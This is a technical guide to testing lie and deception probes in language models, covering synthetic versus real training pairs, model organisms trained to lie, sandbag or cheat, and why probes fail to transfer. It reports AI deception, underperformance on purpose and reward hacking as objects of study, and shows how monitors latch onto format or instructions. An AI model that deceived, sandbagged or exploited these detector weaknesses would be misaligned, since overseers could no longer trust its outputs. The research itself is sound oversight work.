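That signal may still be something other than the property. If real cheating solutions are shorter than clean ones and the synthetic pairs are matched for length, a direction that tracks length would produce the same pattern. So the direction learned from real data should also work on a second real source with different stylistic patterns. The synthetic set also has to be large enough. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, a useless direction's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so anything between about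 0.32 and 0.68 is compatible with chance.

If a direction learned from real examples works on the synthetic pairs, but one learned from the synthetic pairs fails on real examples, the synthetic pairs probably vary the instruction along with the property. Logistic regression can't separate the two when they always occur together, because nothing in the data shows which of them matters. The tester needs pairs in which the instruction varies independently of the property.

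If a direction learned from real examples fails on held-out real examples, the tester has found no usable direction in the real data, perhaps because there are too few examples or the layer is wrong. A perfect score on synthetic pairs is then suspicious. If a direction learned from synthetic pairs fails on held-out synthetic pairs, this suggests that the pairs don't change the model's state consistently.

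Passing all four tests is the best result, but a direction that tracks some other difference shared by both kinds of data would also pass. The placebo should therefore go through the same four tests. In the first gradient-routing experiment, a synthetic direction appeared to work on training data, but so did a placebo direction based on vampires and werewolves.

The second experiment provides only half the results in this table. In the residual stream, the direction learned from hand-written pairs scored 0.37 on real rollouts and the true-label direction scored 0.69. wassname doesn't report how the true-label direction scored on the synthetic pairs, so we can't tell whether those pairs lack a cheating signal or mix it with something else.

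### When the model never enters the state

Synthetic pairs can lack the property being tested even when their text looks right. If a test shows the model a conversation in which another assistant lies, the model is reading a lie, not telling one. Its activations may reflect that the statement is false, but we shouldn't expect them to shift along a direction that tracks the model's own lying. Placing a lie written by someone else in the model's own turn causes a similar problem, because the model might have been about to tell the truth.

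The measured token can also come too early. A model may not start to cheat until halfway through a solution, so the activations at the end of the prompt might contain no trace of what it will do. If scoring several token positions gives an AUROC of 0.5 at the end of the prompt and a higher one during the answer, the first position was probably too early. The rise is only weak evidence for the direction, though, because the words of the answer also start to reveal the class.

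Some behaviour exists only after training. The original Qwen3 model can process a cheating solution it is shown, but it hasn't yet learnt to write one. This is a good reason to take examples from a checkpoint where the behaviour has appeared, as wassname did in the second experiment.

### Test models that believe the opposite of what they say

Another difficulty is that training a model to misbehave may not make it lie. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It could have come to believe the claim or be giving the answer automatically. A lie detector that doesn't flag the answer in those cases may be working correctly.

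For *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute looked at seven families of model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Three of the studies had checked only that the models behaved as intended.

Asking a model about itself isn't a reliable check. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these model organisms, answered 160 questions about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to show, and falsely confessed to having them 31 times. Two newer Qwen models did so one and four times.

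The institute therefore built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours included inventing citations, doing badly on mathematics questions asked in English, and secretly assuming that the user is a woman. The researchers wrote a system prompt describing each behaviour and had the base model answer about 2,000 questions under it. They used another model to tidy up the answers, then trained the base model on them without the prompt. The hidden belief appears in the resulting models' written reasoning, but their answers contain denials of it.

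The first check on these beliefs filtered out every response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. But training had taught the models to write such reasoning, so it might not reflect what they compute. The second check used tasks that were unlike the training questions and involved the belief without mentioning it. One asked the model to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender.

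The models acted on the trained gender in 60 per cent of such cases for one Qwen version and 78 per cent for the other. An earlier model organism, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time. The models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of unfamiliar problems. Even a consistent model wouldn't reach 100 per cent, because many of the tasks can be answered without using the belief.

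The researchers then compared lie detectors on these models and on base models prompted to lie. The first detector was a probe like the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and scored the activation at its yes or no. The training data for this detector included both lies that the model admitted and lies that it denied, so the word "no" couldn't reveal the label. For the third, they asked 50 unrelated questions and classified the probabilities of the answers. The table gives medians.

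| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted / trained lies | AUROC, prompted / trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

All three detectors would have passed a test that used only prompted lies. The researchers refitted each detector on each trained model, so they weren't using outdated probes on changed weights. The first probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies is near chance, but its AUROC is still 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the cutoff, though the ranking also got worse.

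Training doesn't explain every failure. The researchers gave the gender secret to a base model through a system prompt, without training it. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this version, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained version. The probe on the answer scored 0.50, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it failed on this kind of lie even without training. A comparison between general prompted lies and trained lies would have missed this.

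Verifying beliefs also biases the sample towards detectable lies, because a researcher has to detect a lie to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Here, every confirmed lie showed up in the model's written reasoning. A language model that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers attribute part of its success to their selection method. The test models' training data came from a system prompt, so these models may also resemble prompted ones more than models that learnt to lie in some other way.

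Verification can also reveal wrong labels. One existing dataset pressures models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The institute had another model check the supposedly correct answers, and that model disagreed with 34 per cent of them in examples labelled as lies and 13 per cent in examples labelled as honest. The checker can be wrong too, and the researchers are unsure how much this affects published results. If, for example, a third of the examples labelled as lies were honest, a perfect detector would appear to miss a third of all lies, and its AUROC would be 0.83.

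### On-policy lies aren't enough

If lies written by other authors teach a detector the wrong features, training it on the model's own lies should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, most of them on-policy. They first asked a question neutrally to establish what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged whether the second was a lie.

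They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. Combining more datasets didn't close the gap. Hopkins and colleagues note that methods based on activations might do better than these fine-tuned detectors, but the result shows that on-policy text doesn't guarantee transfer.

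Transfer depended more on surface similarity than on the type of lie. Training the detectors on a model's denials that it could read ASCII art helped them recognise deliberately bad chess moves, because both involve claims of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

The examples suggest how a detector could score 0.95 without detecting deception. In one chess example, the lying model had been told it would be shut down if it played too well, while the honest model had been told only that it was a strong player. A detector given the whole conversation could learn to detect the threat. On-policy answers don't solve this, because the tester still writes the prompts that produce them.

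The same data may also make a good deception detector appear to fail. In another setting, a star marks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model picks that option and then justifies it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer. The explanation would then be wrong but not a lie, so a good detector shouldn't respond to it. Similarly, a model playing a company spokesman may hold different beliefs while it plays the role, in which case its false statements might not be lies either.

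The labels are also uncertain. The GPT-5 check changed about 25 per cent of them overall, and 46 per cent in a setting that tests whether models favour their own earlier statements. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sampled cases of sycophancy, but on only seven of ten cases of unfaithful reasoning. Under the earlier labels, any change towards the user's view counted as sycophancy, although some answers would have changed by chance. A detector trained on such labels could easily learn to recognise agreement with the user instead of sycophancy.

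### Synthetic pairs that did transfer

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, reports a more encouraging result with very simple pairs. (Clark appears to be wassname, the name in the paper's contact address and code repository.) Each of the 800 pairs inserts "honest" and "dishonest" into the same template, such as a statement about the assistant's character followed by a question about the capital of France. The text stops before the model answers, and the activations come from the text's last token.

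Stopping there avoids off-policy answers because the pair contains no answers. Clark argues that if the two prompts would lead to different answers, something in the model must already differ at this point. He acknowledges that the last token may not hold all of that information, since the model can also attend to earlier tokens. His pairs therefore reduce the problem of using text the model didn't write, but they may measure the model too early.

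Clark trained an adapter that changes some of the model's weights, instead of adding an average difference to the activations. A setting of $+1$ should move activations one way along the honesty axis and $-1$ the other way, while penalties keep the text fluent and the effects in order. Training doesn't determine which setting corresponds to honesty, so he chose the sign afterwards using a small validation set.

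He tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, in which honesty conflicts with values such as loyalty. The measure, Steering F1, rises when answers change in the intended direction and falls when they change in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions. In Gemma 3 1B, the adapter scored 31.2. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, and more elaborate prompts scored 13.0. The adapter changed about 30 per cent of the relevant answers, fewer than 2 per cent of them in the wrong direction.

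Adding a plain direction to the activations scored 0.0. The adapter's result suggests that the fitting method caused this low score, though a tester who had tried only the plain direction might have concluded that the pairs contained nothing useful. The plain direction changed no answers, even on unrelated questions, so it might have been too weak.

The evidence that the adapter tracks honesty is weaker. Clark added 40 control questions that honesty shouldn't affect, about arithmetic and arbitrary preferences such as a favourite colour. The adapter changed 47.0 per cent of those answers, while simple prompting changed 13.4 per cent. In OLMo 3 7B, moving from $-1$ to $+1$ shifted the log-odds of the answers by 0.8 on honesty questions, 1.0 on arithmetic and 1.6 on preferences. An effect on arithmetic could make sense, since a dishonest model might give wrong answers. The effect on preferences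 suggests that the adapter also changes how the model answers forced-choice questions in general.

The results also vary between models and training runs. With default settings, Steering F1 fell from 38.7 in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to 5.5 in one with 4 billion, although larger models sometimes did well after a search for better settings. Clark trained adapters for five other values. These beat the elaborate prompts on four of the values, but the score for friendliness was 12.8, with a standard deviation of 15.1 over three runs.

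The dilemmas are also synthetic, and they test whether an adapter changes answers, so the study provides little evidence about detecting lies that a model tells unprompted. But it shows that artificial pairs can produce an effect on text that looks nothing like them, so it is unreasonable to reject synthetic pairs in general.

### A checklist for building pairs

1. Decide what state the model should be in, such as knowing the answer while asserting something else. Measure a token at which it should already be in that state, and check a few later ones too.
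2. Use a version of the model that shows the behaviour. If the behaviour comes from training, take examples from a checkpoint after it has appeared.
3. Have the tested model write both members of each pair. If examples of one class have to come from another source, take equally many of the other class from that source.
4. Vary the instructions independently of the label. Include honest answers given under pressure to lie, and lies that no instruction asked for.
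5. Establish what the model believes by asking neutrally several times, and drop pairs where its answers are inconsistent. Then check the belief on a task that depends on it without mentioning it.
6. Read a random sample of both classes, correct the labels, and report how many changed. If that share is large, correct the rest before scoring anything.
7. Try to predict the labels from length, from the words alone, and from the prompt without the answer. If any of these works much better than chance, rewrite the pairs.
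8. Write placebo pairs by the same procedure and with the same number of examples, and put them through every test.
9. Collect real examples from at least two sources, even if there are only a few dozen, and run all four combinations of synthetic and real data.

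## Finding out why transfer failed

A direction that works on its own source and fails on another may need a new cutoff, a new layer or new training data. The table lists six questions in an order that avoids wasted work. For example, collecting better training data is pointless if no probe can detect the property in the target data, or if a new cutoff would solve the problem.

| Question | Test | What the result implies |
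|---|---|---|
| Is the property readable in the target data? | Fit a probe on part of the target data and score it on the rest | If this probe fails too, the learned direction isn't the main problem |
| Is only the cutoff wrong? | Compare the AUROC on the two sources | If it barely changes, a new cutoff is enough |
| Is the layer or token averaging wrong? | Refit on the source data at other layers and tokens, and score each version on the target | If one version transfers, test it on a further source |
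| Did format drive the score? | Change the format without changing the label | If the scores follow the format, so does the direction |
| Was the training data too narrow? | Replace some training examples with more varied ones, keeping the total fixed | If transfer improves, collect more varied data, not just more data |
| Did the fit choose the wrong direction in a usable subspace? | Refit on the source data using subsets of its principal components | If a subset transfers, the source data contain a better direction |

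All six tests need labelled examples from the target source, so a repaired direction has to pass on a new one.

### Is the property readable in the target data?

One researcher fitted deception probes on five open models with one to nine billion parameters, using responses that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released. The three datasets covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out responses from the dataset they were fitted on, but the 30 transfers between datasets averaged 0.468. The transferred probes therefore missed information about the labels that was present in the target activations.

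That information may not have been about deception. Probes fitted on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging responses, even in the smallest model, but the researcher later found that the benchmark each question came from alone predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.946. All the responses also came from a 70B model, so the smaller models were only processing them as input and may never have been in a deceptive state. A probe fitted on the target should therefore have to outperform classifiers given only the text or only the source of each example.

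If the target probe fails, the tester should try other tokens before concluding that the information is absent. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied lies that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct told without being instructed to, in scenarios that gave it a reason to lie. A probe fitted and tested on these lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.530 at the last token of the prompt and 0.934 on the tokens of the response.

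When the target probe succeeds, its AUROC shows how much separation the transferred probe could have achieved. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, converts each AUROC into a distance between the classes, assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and takes the ratio:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC of transferred probe})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC of target probe})}.$$

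Tsatsos took probes for harmful requests from four base models and tested them on reasoning models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from those models. The difference-of-means direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation. So when a probe fails on a new model version, the change of version may not be the cause, even if the direction has clearly moved.

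### Is only the cutoff wrong?

Tsatsos also tested the probes fitted on XSTest on new prompts. In XSTest, safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. For example, a safe request may be about killing a Python process. A cutoff that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. If the scores in both sets are normally distributed with equal spread, the toxic OR-Bench prompts scored about 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations lower on average than the unsafe XSTest prompts. Part of the gap may be due to inflated scores on XSTest, if the cutoff was set on the same prompts used to fit the probes.

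Changing the cutoff wouldn't have been enough, because the probes also ranked prompts less accurately. Their AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on held-out types of XSTest prompt, but between 0.669 and 0.840 when separating OR-Bench's toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.640 on the same task, slightly below the weakest probe.

Very uneven errors are another reason to check the cutoff. Luikham fitted probes on instructed deception to classify responses as honest answers, fabrications or omissions. On spontaneous deception, the probes correctly classified 99.5 per cent of honest answers but only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. Either the scores had shifted towards "honest", or spontaneous lies hardly moved activations along the learned directions. A separate AUROC for each type of lie would help distinguish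 these explanations.

### Is the layer or token averaging wrong?

Transfer can depend strongly on the layer. Luikham's honest-or-deceptive probes, when fitted on instructed deception, scored 0.500 on spontaneous deception at layers 20 to 25 and 0.873 at layer 35. (A balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 can also come from a cutoff that puts every response in the same class, which is a good reason to check the cutoff first.)

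Similar methods can also give very different results on the same model. In the study of smaller models, a probe fitted on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.157 on sandbagging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports 0.606 for the same transfer. Both studies averaged activations over the response and used logistic regression, but the first used a layer about a quarter of the way through the model and the second used one near the middle. The layer may not explain the whole difference, since the studies also labelled the responses differently.

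Details that a paper leaves out can affect the scores. Noël computed a published measure of evaluation awareness in 12 ways that all fitted its description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to average over blank tokens. This choice accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor. The tester should therefore reproduce the original score on the original data before trying to explain a failure elsewhere.

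In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) used four Gemma 3 models and three datasets to try to separate the effect of the layer from that of the direction. The RepE dataset contains factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, Role contains role-play, and MASK contains answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. Within each dataset, probes on the last token of the response scored at least 0.982. The table gives the AUROC for every transfer, with averages calculated from the published values.

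| Fitted on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE → Role | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| RepE → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role → RepE | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → RepE | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → Role | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Kumar concludes that types of deception become more distinct as models grow, but average transfer performance rises slightly up to 12B and falls only at 27B. Individual transfers also vary widely around that average. In the 4B model, the role-play probe works fairly well on both other datasets, while the RepE probe usually scores honest MASK answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

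Each of these probes used the layer that worked best on its own dataset. For the two larger models, Kumar applied the same weights at the layer that worked best on the target dataset, and then refitted the probe on the source data at that layer.

| Version of the probe | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset's best layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| Same weights, target dataset's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
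| Refitted on source data at the target's best layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |

Refitting at the target's best layer was slightly worse than using the original layer. Kumar concludes from this that the datasets have different deception directions and that the choice of layer did not cause the failure, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The top row should match the averages in the transfer table, 0.58 and 0.42, but it is well above both, so at least one set of figures may contain an error. Also, the layer that works best within the target dataset may not be the best one for transfer. On RepE, every layer after the first 30 per cent scored above 0.996, so picking the best of them is nearly arbitrary. A fairer test would refit the probe at every layer, choose the layer that transfers best on some of the target examples, and score it on the rest.

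### Did format drive the score?

A tester can find out whether a direction tracks format by varying format and label independently. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use. Such probes usually contrast benchmark questions with chat requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova added chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and used lines of everyday dialogue as stand-ins for casually worded evaluations. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

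| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluations | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe's predictions tracked the format in every column. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was relying on layout rather than formal language.

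The probe trained on all four groups could have learnt to recognise content from ShareGPT, the collection that supplied both groups of chat requests but neither evaluation group. The test examples came from a random split of the same sources, so recognising that content could explain why the new probe seems to solve the problem.

The effect of format can also depend on which tokens' activations the tester averages. In a follow-up to the study of smaller models, the same researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. One role-play probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over the response's last four tokens. The table gives their AUROCs on sandbagging in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

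| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change of format raised one score by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. The researcher had chosen this comparison in advance, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two changes was 0.35 to 0.45. Testing only one way of averaging would have led to the wrong general conclusion about the effect of format.

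The format alone doesn't explain the reversed ranking. In earlier trials, removing just the markup tags hardly changed the transfer score. Using the fixed sentence removes much more, including the reasoning that helped determine each label, so a low score on it may not mean that the probe missed any deception.

Some suspected cues are easier to measure than to rewrite. Kumar tested whether the deception probes were really detecting uncertainty, measured by how spread out the model's next-token predictions were. The absolute correlation between uncertainty and the probe score never exceeded 0.454, and removing the variation that uncertainty could explain lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty didn't account for the probes' success within a dataset.

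### Was the training data too narrow?

In Kumar's RepE data, between 29 and 41 per cent of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer even though the model had been told to lie. The probes detected these failed lies about as well as successful ones. AUROC was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones in the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model. The check for failed lies was crude. It only searched for the expected answer, so it once counted "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But a probe that detected false answers should still have done worse on the failed lies. These probes seem to track the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention that the instruction creates.

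They also did poorly when an instruction changed the style of the response. For example, Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate or in slang. Across eight styles, the average AUROC was 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B model, 0.609 in the 12B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. Kumar then added responses in four of the styles to the training data for the 4B and 27B models. The table gives the average AUROC on the other four styles.

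| Training data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain responses, original experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain responses, later experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Plain responses and four styles, later experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the recovery to the varied training data, but in the 27B model the later experiment also switched from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, the probe fitted only on plain responses already scored 0.921. If nothing else changed, the layer accounts for 0.436 of the improvement and the varied data for 0.062. Checking the layer first would have solved most of the problem in this case without collecting any new data.

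The unfamiliar styles also came with the same instructions as before, to answer either honestly or falsely. The improved probe may therefore only be better at recognising the instruction, as Kumar acknowledges.

The wording of the instructions can matter far more than the facts in the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in their performance, while the choice of factual dataset explained 2.5 per cent. Collecting more facts under the same instructions would probably do little to improve such probes.

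In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), more training data sometimes made probes worse at detecting new types of lies. The probes were trained on lies the model had been told to tell, and the paper suggests that they partly detected the system prompt asking for a lie. In Llama 3.3 70B, their performance fell least on a game in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie.

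A tester can check whether the training data is too narrow by replacing half of the examples with lies that arose in other ways, keeping the total number fixed. Joint training across truth domains produced a widely useful direction. Training only on lies from a different source can also help. Luikham's probe for spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed lies, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.893 on spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe fitted on them has to rely on features that appear more widely.

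### Did the fit choose the wrong direction in a usable subspace?

Yoo and Skapars tested whether role-play data contain a better direction than the one logistic regression finds. They fitted probes on 231 role-play responses and tested them on sandbagging and two other kinds of deception, both involving insider trading. In one, a model that has traded on inside information decides whether to report it. In the other, a model that has already hidden such a trade has to confirm that it used no inside information.

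Probes fitted on target data within the 100 highest-variance principal components of the role-play activations had AUROCs of 0.936 on reporting, 0.950 on confirmation and 0.869 on sandbagging, so this subspace contained enough information to detect all three. The ordinary role-play probe reached only 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606. By Tsatsos's formula, it kept 36, 70 and 24 per cent of the available separation.

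They then searched for components that transfer. Starting with none, they tried adding each of the 100 components in turn, refitting the probe on role-play data each time, and kept the one that raised the target AUROC most. They repeated this until no component added more than 0.001. On average, they kept 15 components for reporting, 8 for confirmation and 14 for sandbagging. The table compares the results on the two harder targets.

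| How the probe was fitted | Reporting | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, 100 role-play components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search gives a rough upper bound on transfer because it uses target labels to choose the components. The bound isn't strict, because a search that adds one component at a time can miss a better combination. Yoo and Skapars scored each choice on target examples that the search hadn't used, so the search couldn't fit noise in the examples used for scoring. But the choice could still depend on peculiarities of the target dataset, and nobody could make it for a new source without labels.

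#### Why variance and probe weights pick the wrong components

Suppose a role-play dataset has three independent components, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The table gives each component's average for deceptive responses minus its average for honest ones.

| Component | Gap in role-play | Gap in target | Target AUROC of a role-play probe that uses only this component |
|---|---|---|---|
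| A | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 0.02 |

With equally common classes, A has the most variance in the role-play data because the classes are furthest apart along it. A probe trained on role-play also gives A the most weight, although A is useless on the target. A probe trained on the target gives C the most weight, but refitting on role-play gives C the wrong sign for the target, so only B transfers. With all three components, the role-play probe has a target AUROC of 0.42, while a target probe would reach 0.99.

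Yoo and Skapars found the same problems in real activations. The search chose 13 components when run on all the reporting data. Only two of these were among the 13 with the most variance, and only one was among the 15 with the largest weights in the role-play probe. Choosing by variance worked as well as the search only on confirmation, where the ordinary probe already did well. Choosing by role-play weights worked about as well as using the full activations. Choosing by target weights worked well on reporting but fell below chance on sandbagging, as C does in the example.

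#### What the language-model judge recovers

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without target data. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with lower ratings for surface cues. No component was rated above 6, and 19 were rated 6 in both runs.

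On reporting, probes fitted on these 19 components closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search. On sandbagging, they closed 25 per cent. They did better than probes fitted on the 19 components with the most variance on both targets, and better than probes fitted on the 81 rejected components on all three targets. One component that scored 6 contrasted denial or deflection with giving details, which could plausibly matter in many settings. Another contrasted language about medical leave with language about projects and scored only 3, although the search had chosen it for both reporting and sandbagging. The judge's descriptions are therefore useful but unreliable.

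The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset. Random sets of 19 components would be a useful control, because removing some of the components that the role-play probe weights most heavily could improve transfer regardless of how the judge rated the rest.

#### One direction or many

Kumar also fitted probes on the leading $k$ principal components of the RepE activations. With one component, AUROC ranged from 0.609 to 0.804 across the four models. It was at least 0.908 with five components and at least 0.994 with fifty. Kumar concludes that deception isn't a single direction.

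That doesn't follow, because the first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, not the one that best separates honest from deceptive responses. The ordinary linear probe also scores every response along a single direction, and its AUROC on RepE was at least 0.998 in every model. Even the probe on fifty components uses a single direction, because it combines them into one weight vector. The result shows that the best direction isn't the first component, which agrees with what Yoo and Skapars found about variance. Poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction, although it doesn't rule out one that joint training could find.

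To look for a significant subspace, Kumar calculated the principal components of the difference vectors and compared their variance with a null distribution made by randomly flipping signs. In the 4B and 27B models, no component exceeded the 95th percentile of the null within any dataset. With the datasets pooled, no component exceeded it in any of the four models. Kumar suggests that the probes were still excellent because they combine many features that are individually too weak to detect.

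But if each flip reversed a whole difference vector, the test was very unlikely to find anything. Without centring, such flips change nothing, just as shuffling labels within pairs changes nothing for SVD. Centring removes the shared shift from the real differences but leaves most of it in the flipped ones, whose average is close to zero. The real variance would then tend to be lower than the null variance, especially when the shared shift is strong. The published ratios of the first component's variance to the null's 95th percentile fit this explanation, since they range from 0.798 to 1.000. The failure to find a subspace is therefore probably an artefact of the null.

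## Testing the direction by intervention

A direction can separate held-out examples perfectly without affecting anything the model does. To test for an effect, the tester changes activations along the direction while the model runs and measures how its output changes.

A direction can detect a property without affecting the model's behaviour, as a linear example shows. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the difference between their logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) is $r \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector and the later layers determine the vector $r$. A unit direction $v$ detects the property through the scores $v \cdot h$, but a step along $v$ changes the logit difference in proportion to $r \cdot v$. If $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular, no step along $v$ changes the answer, even though the AUROC can be 1.000.

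The table lists three interventions. The step size $\alpha$ is called the dose, $m$ is a typical score such as the median of $v \cdot h$, and $A$ and $B$ are two examples that differ in the property.

| | Addition | Projection | Coordinate swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New activation | $h + \alpha v$ | $h - (v \cdot h)v + mv$ | $h_A + (v \cdot h_B - v \cdot h_A)v$ |
| Effect in the linear example | $\alpha\,(r \cdot v)$ | $(m - v \cdot h)(r \cdot v)$ | $(v \cdot h_B - v \cdot h_A)(r \cdot v)$ |
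| Random control | Random directions at the same dose | Random subspaces that hold as much energy | Random directions, with steps of the same length |
| Placebo control | A placebo direction at the same dose | Removing a placebo direction | Swapping along a placebo direction |
| Outcome | Change in behaviour for each example and dose | Fall in how often the behaviour occurs | How far A's output moves towards B's |
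| Damage check | Accuracy and fluency on unrelated prompts | The same, plus the error in predicting ordinary text | Output on pairs that differ in another concept |

Suppose a positive example scores 3 along $v$, a negative one scores 1, and $r \cdot v = 0.5$. Adding $2v$ to the negative example or swapping in the positive example's coordinate raises its logit difference by 1. Projection with $m = 0$ lowers the logit difference by 1.5 for the positive example and 0.5 for the negative one, so it pushes both towards the same answer as well as removing their difference along $v$. With $m = 2$, the changes are −0.5 and +0.5, which removes the difference along $v$ without changing the average logit difference.

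The effect of adding $v$ doesn't depend on $v \cdot h$, so adding it can steer the model even if both classes score the same along $v$. Swapping two examples' scores changes the output only if the scores differ and the model responds to that difference. Swapping is therefore the most direct test of whether the model uses what the direction detects.

### Adding the direction

The gap between the two classes' average scores is a natural starting dose, because it moves a negative example about as far as the property normally would. The tester should try several positive and negative doses on validation inputs, then fix one for the test source. The dose needed differs between models. Galeone and colleagues needed 15 units in Gemma 2 2B, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model. These were about 21, 2 and 6 per cent of the activations' typical length, respectively. At excessive doses, Gemma only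 repeated the word "Paris".

Braun and colleagues measure the effect on each held-out question as the change in a logit difference:

$$\Delta m = \big[\text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{unsteered}},$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other answer. They report the average and the share of questions with $\Delta m < 0$, which moved the wrong way.

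Random directions are a weak control. In preliminary experiments on three models, directions for language, gender and programming language disturbed later layers at much smaller doses than differences between random texts did. A larger effect than random directions produce may therefore show only that the model responds to some meaningful contrast. The placebo tests whether the effect is specific to the property.

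### Projecting it out

Pushing activations far enough along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Projecting the direction out of the activations tests whether the model relies on the component already there. One independent researcher argues that every safety probe needs this necessity check, because detection and steering can both succeed when the model doesn't rely on the direction.

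The researcher removed refusal and sycophancy directions from several models. In Llama 3, removing either the difference-of-means or the logistic regression direction reduced refusal. In Gemma 2, removing the difference-of-means direction raised refusal by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic regression direction reduced it. Removing the difference-of-means direction also reduced sycophancy in Llama 3, but removing the logistic regression direction did not.

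The proposed explanation is that a difference of means can mix the property with another feature, such as formality, that varies a lot within each class. Removing the largest within-class principal component before refitting changed the effect in Gemma from +3 to −17 points. The researcher recommends this correction whenever the corrected and original directions have a cosine below 0.80. The rule worked in all 22 cases, but the researcher chose the threshold on those same cases, so the rule still needs testing on held-out cases.

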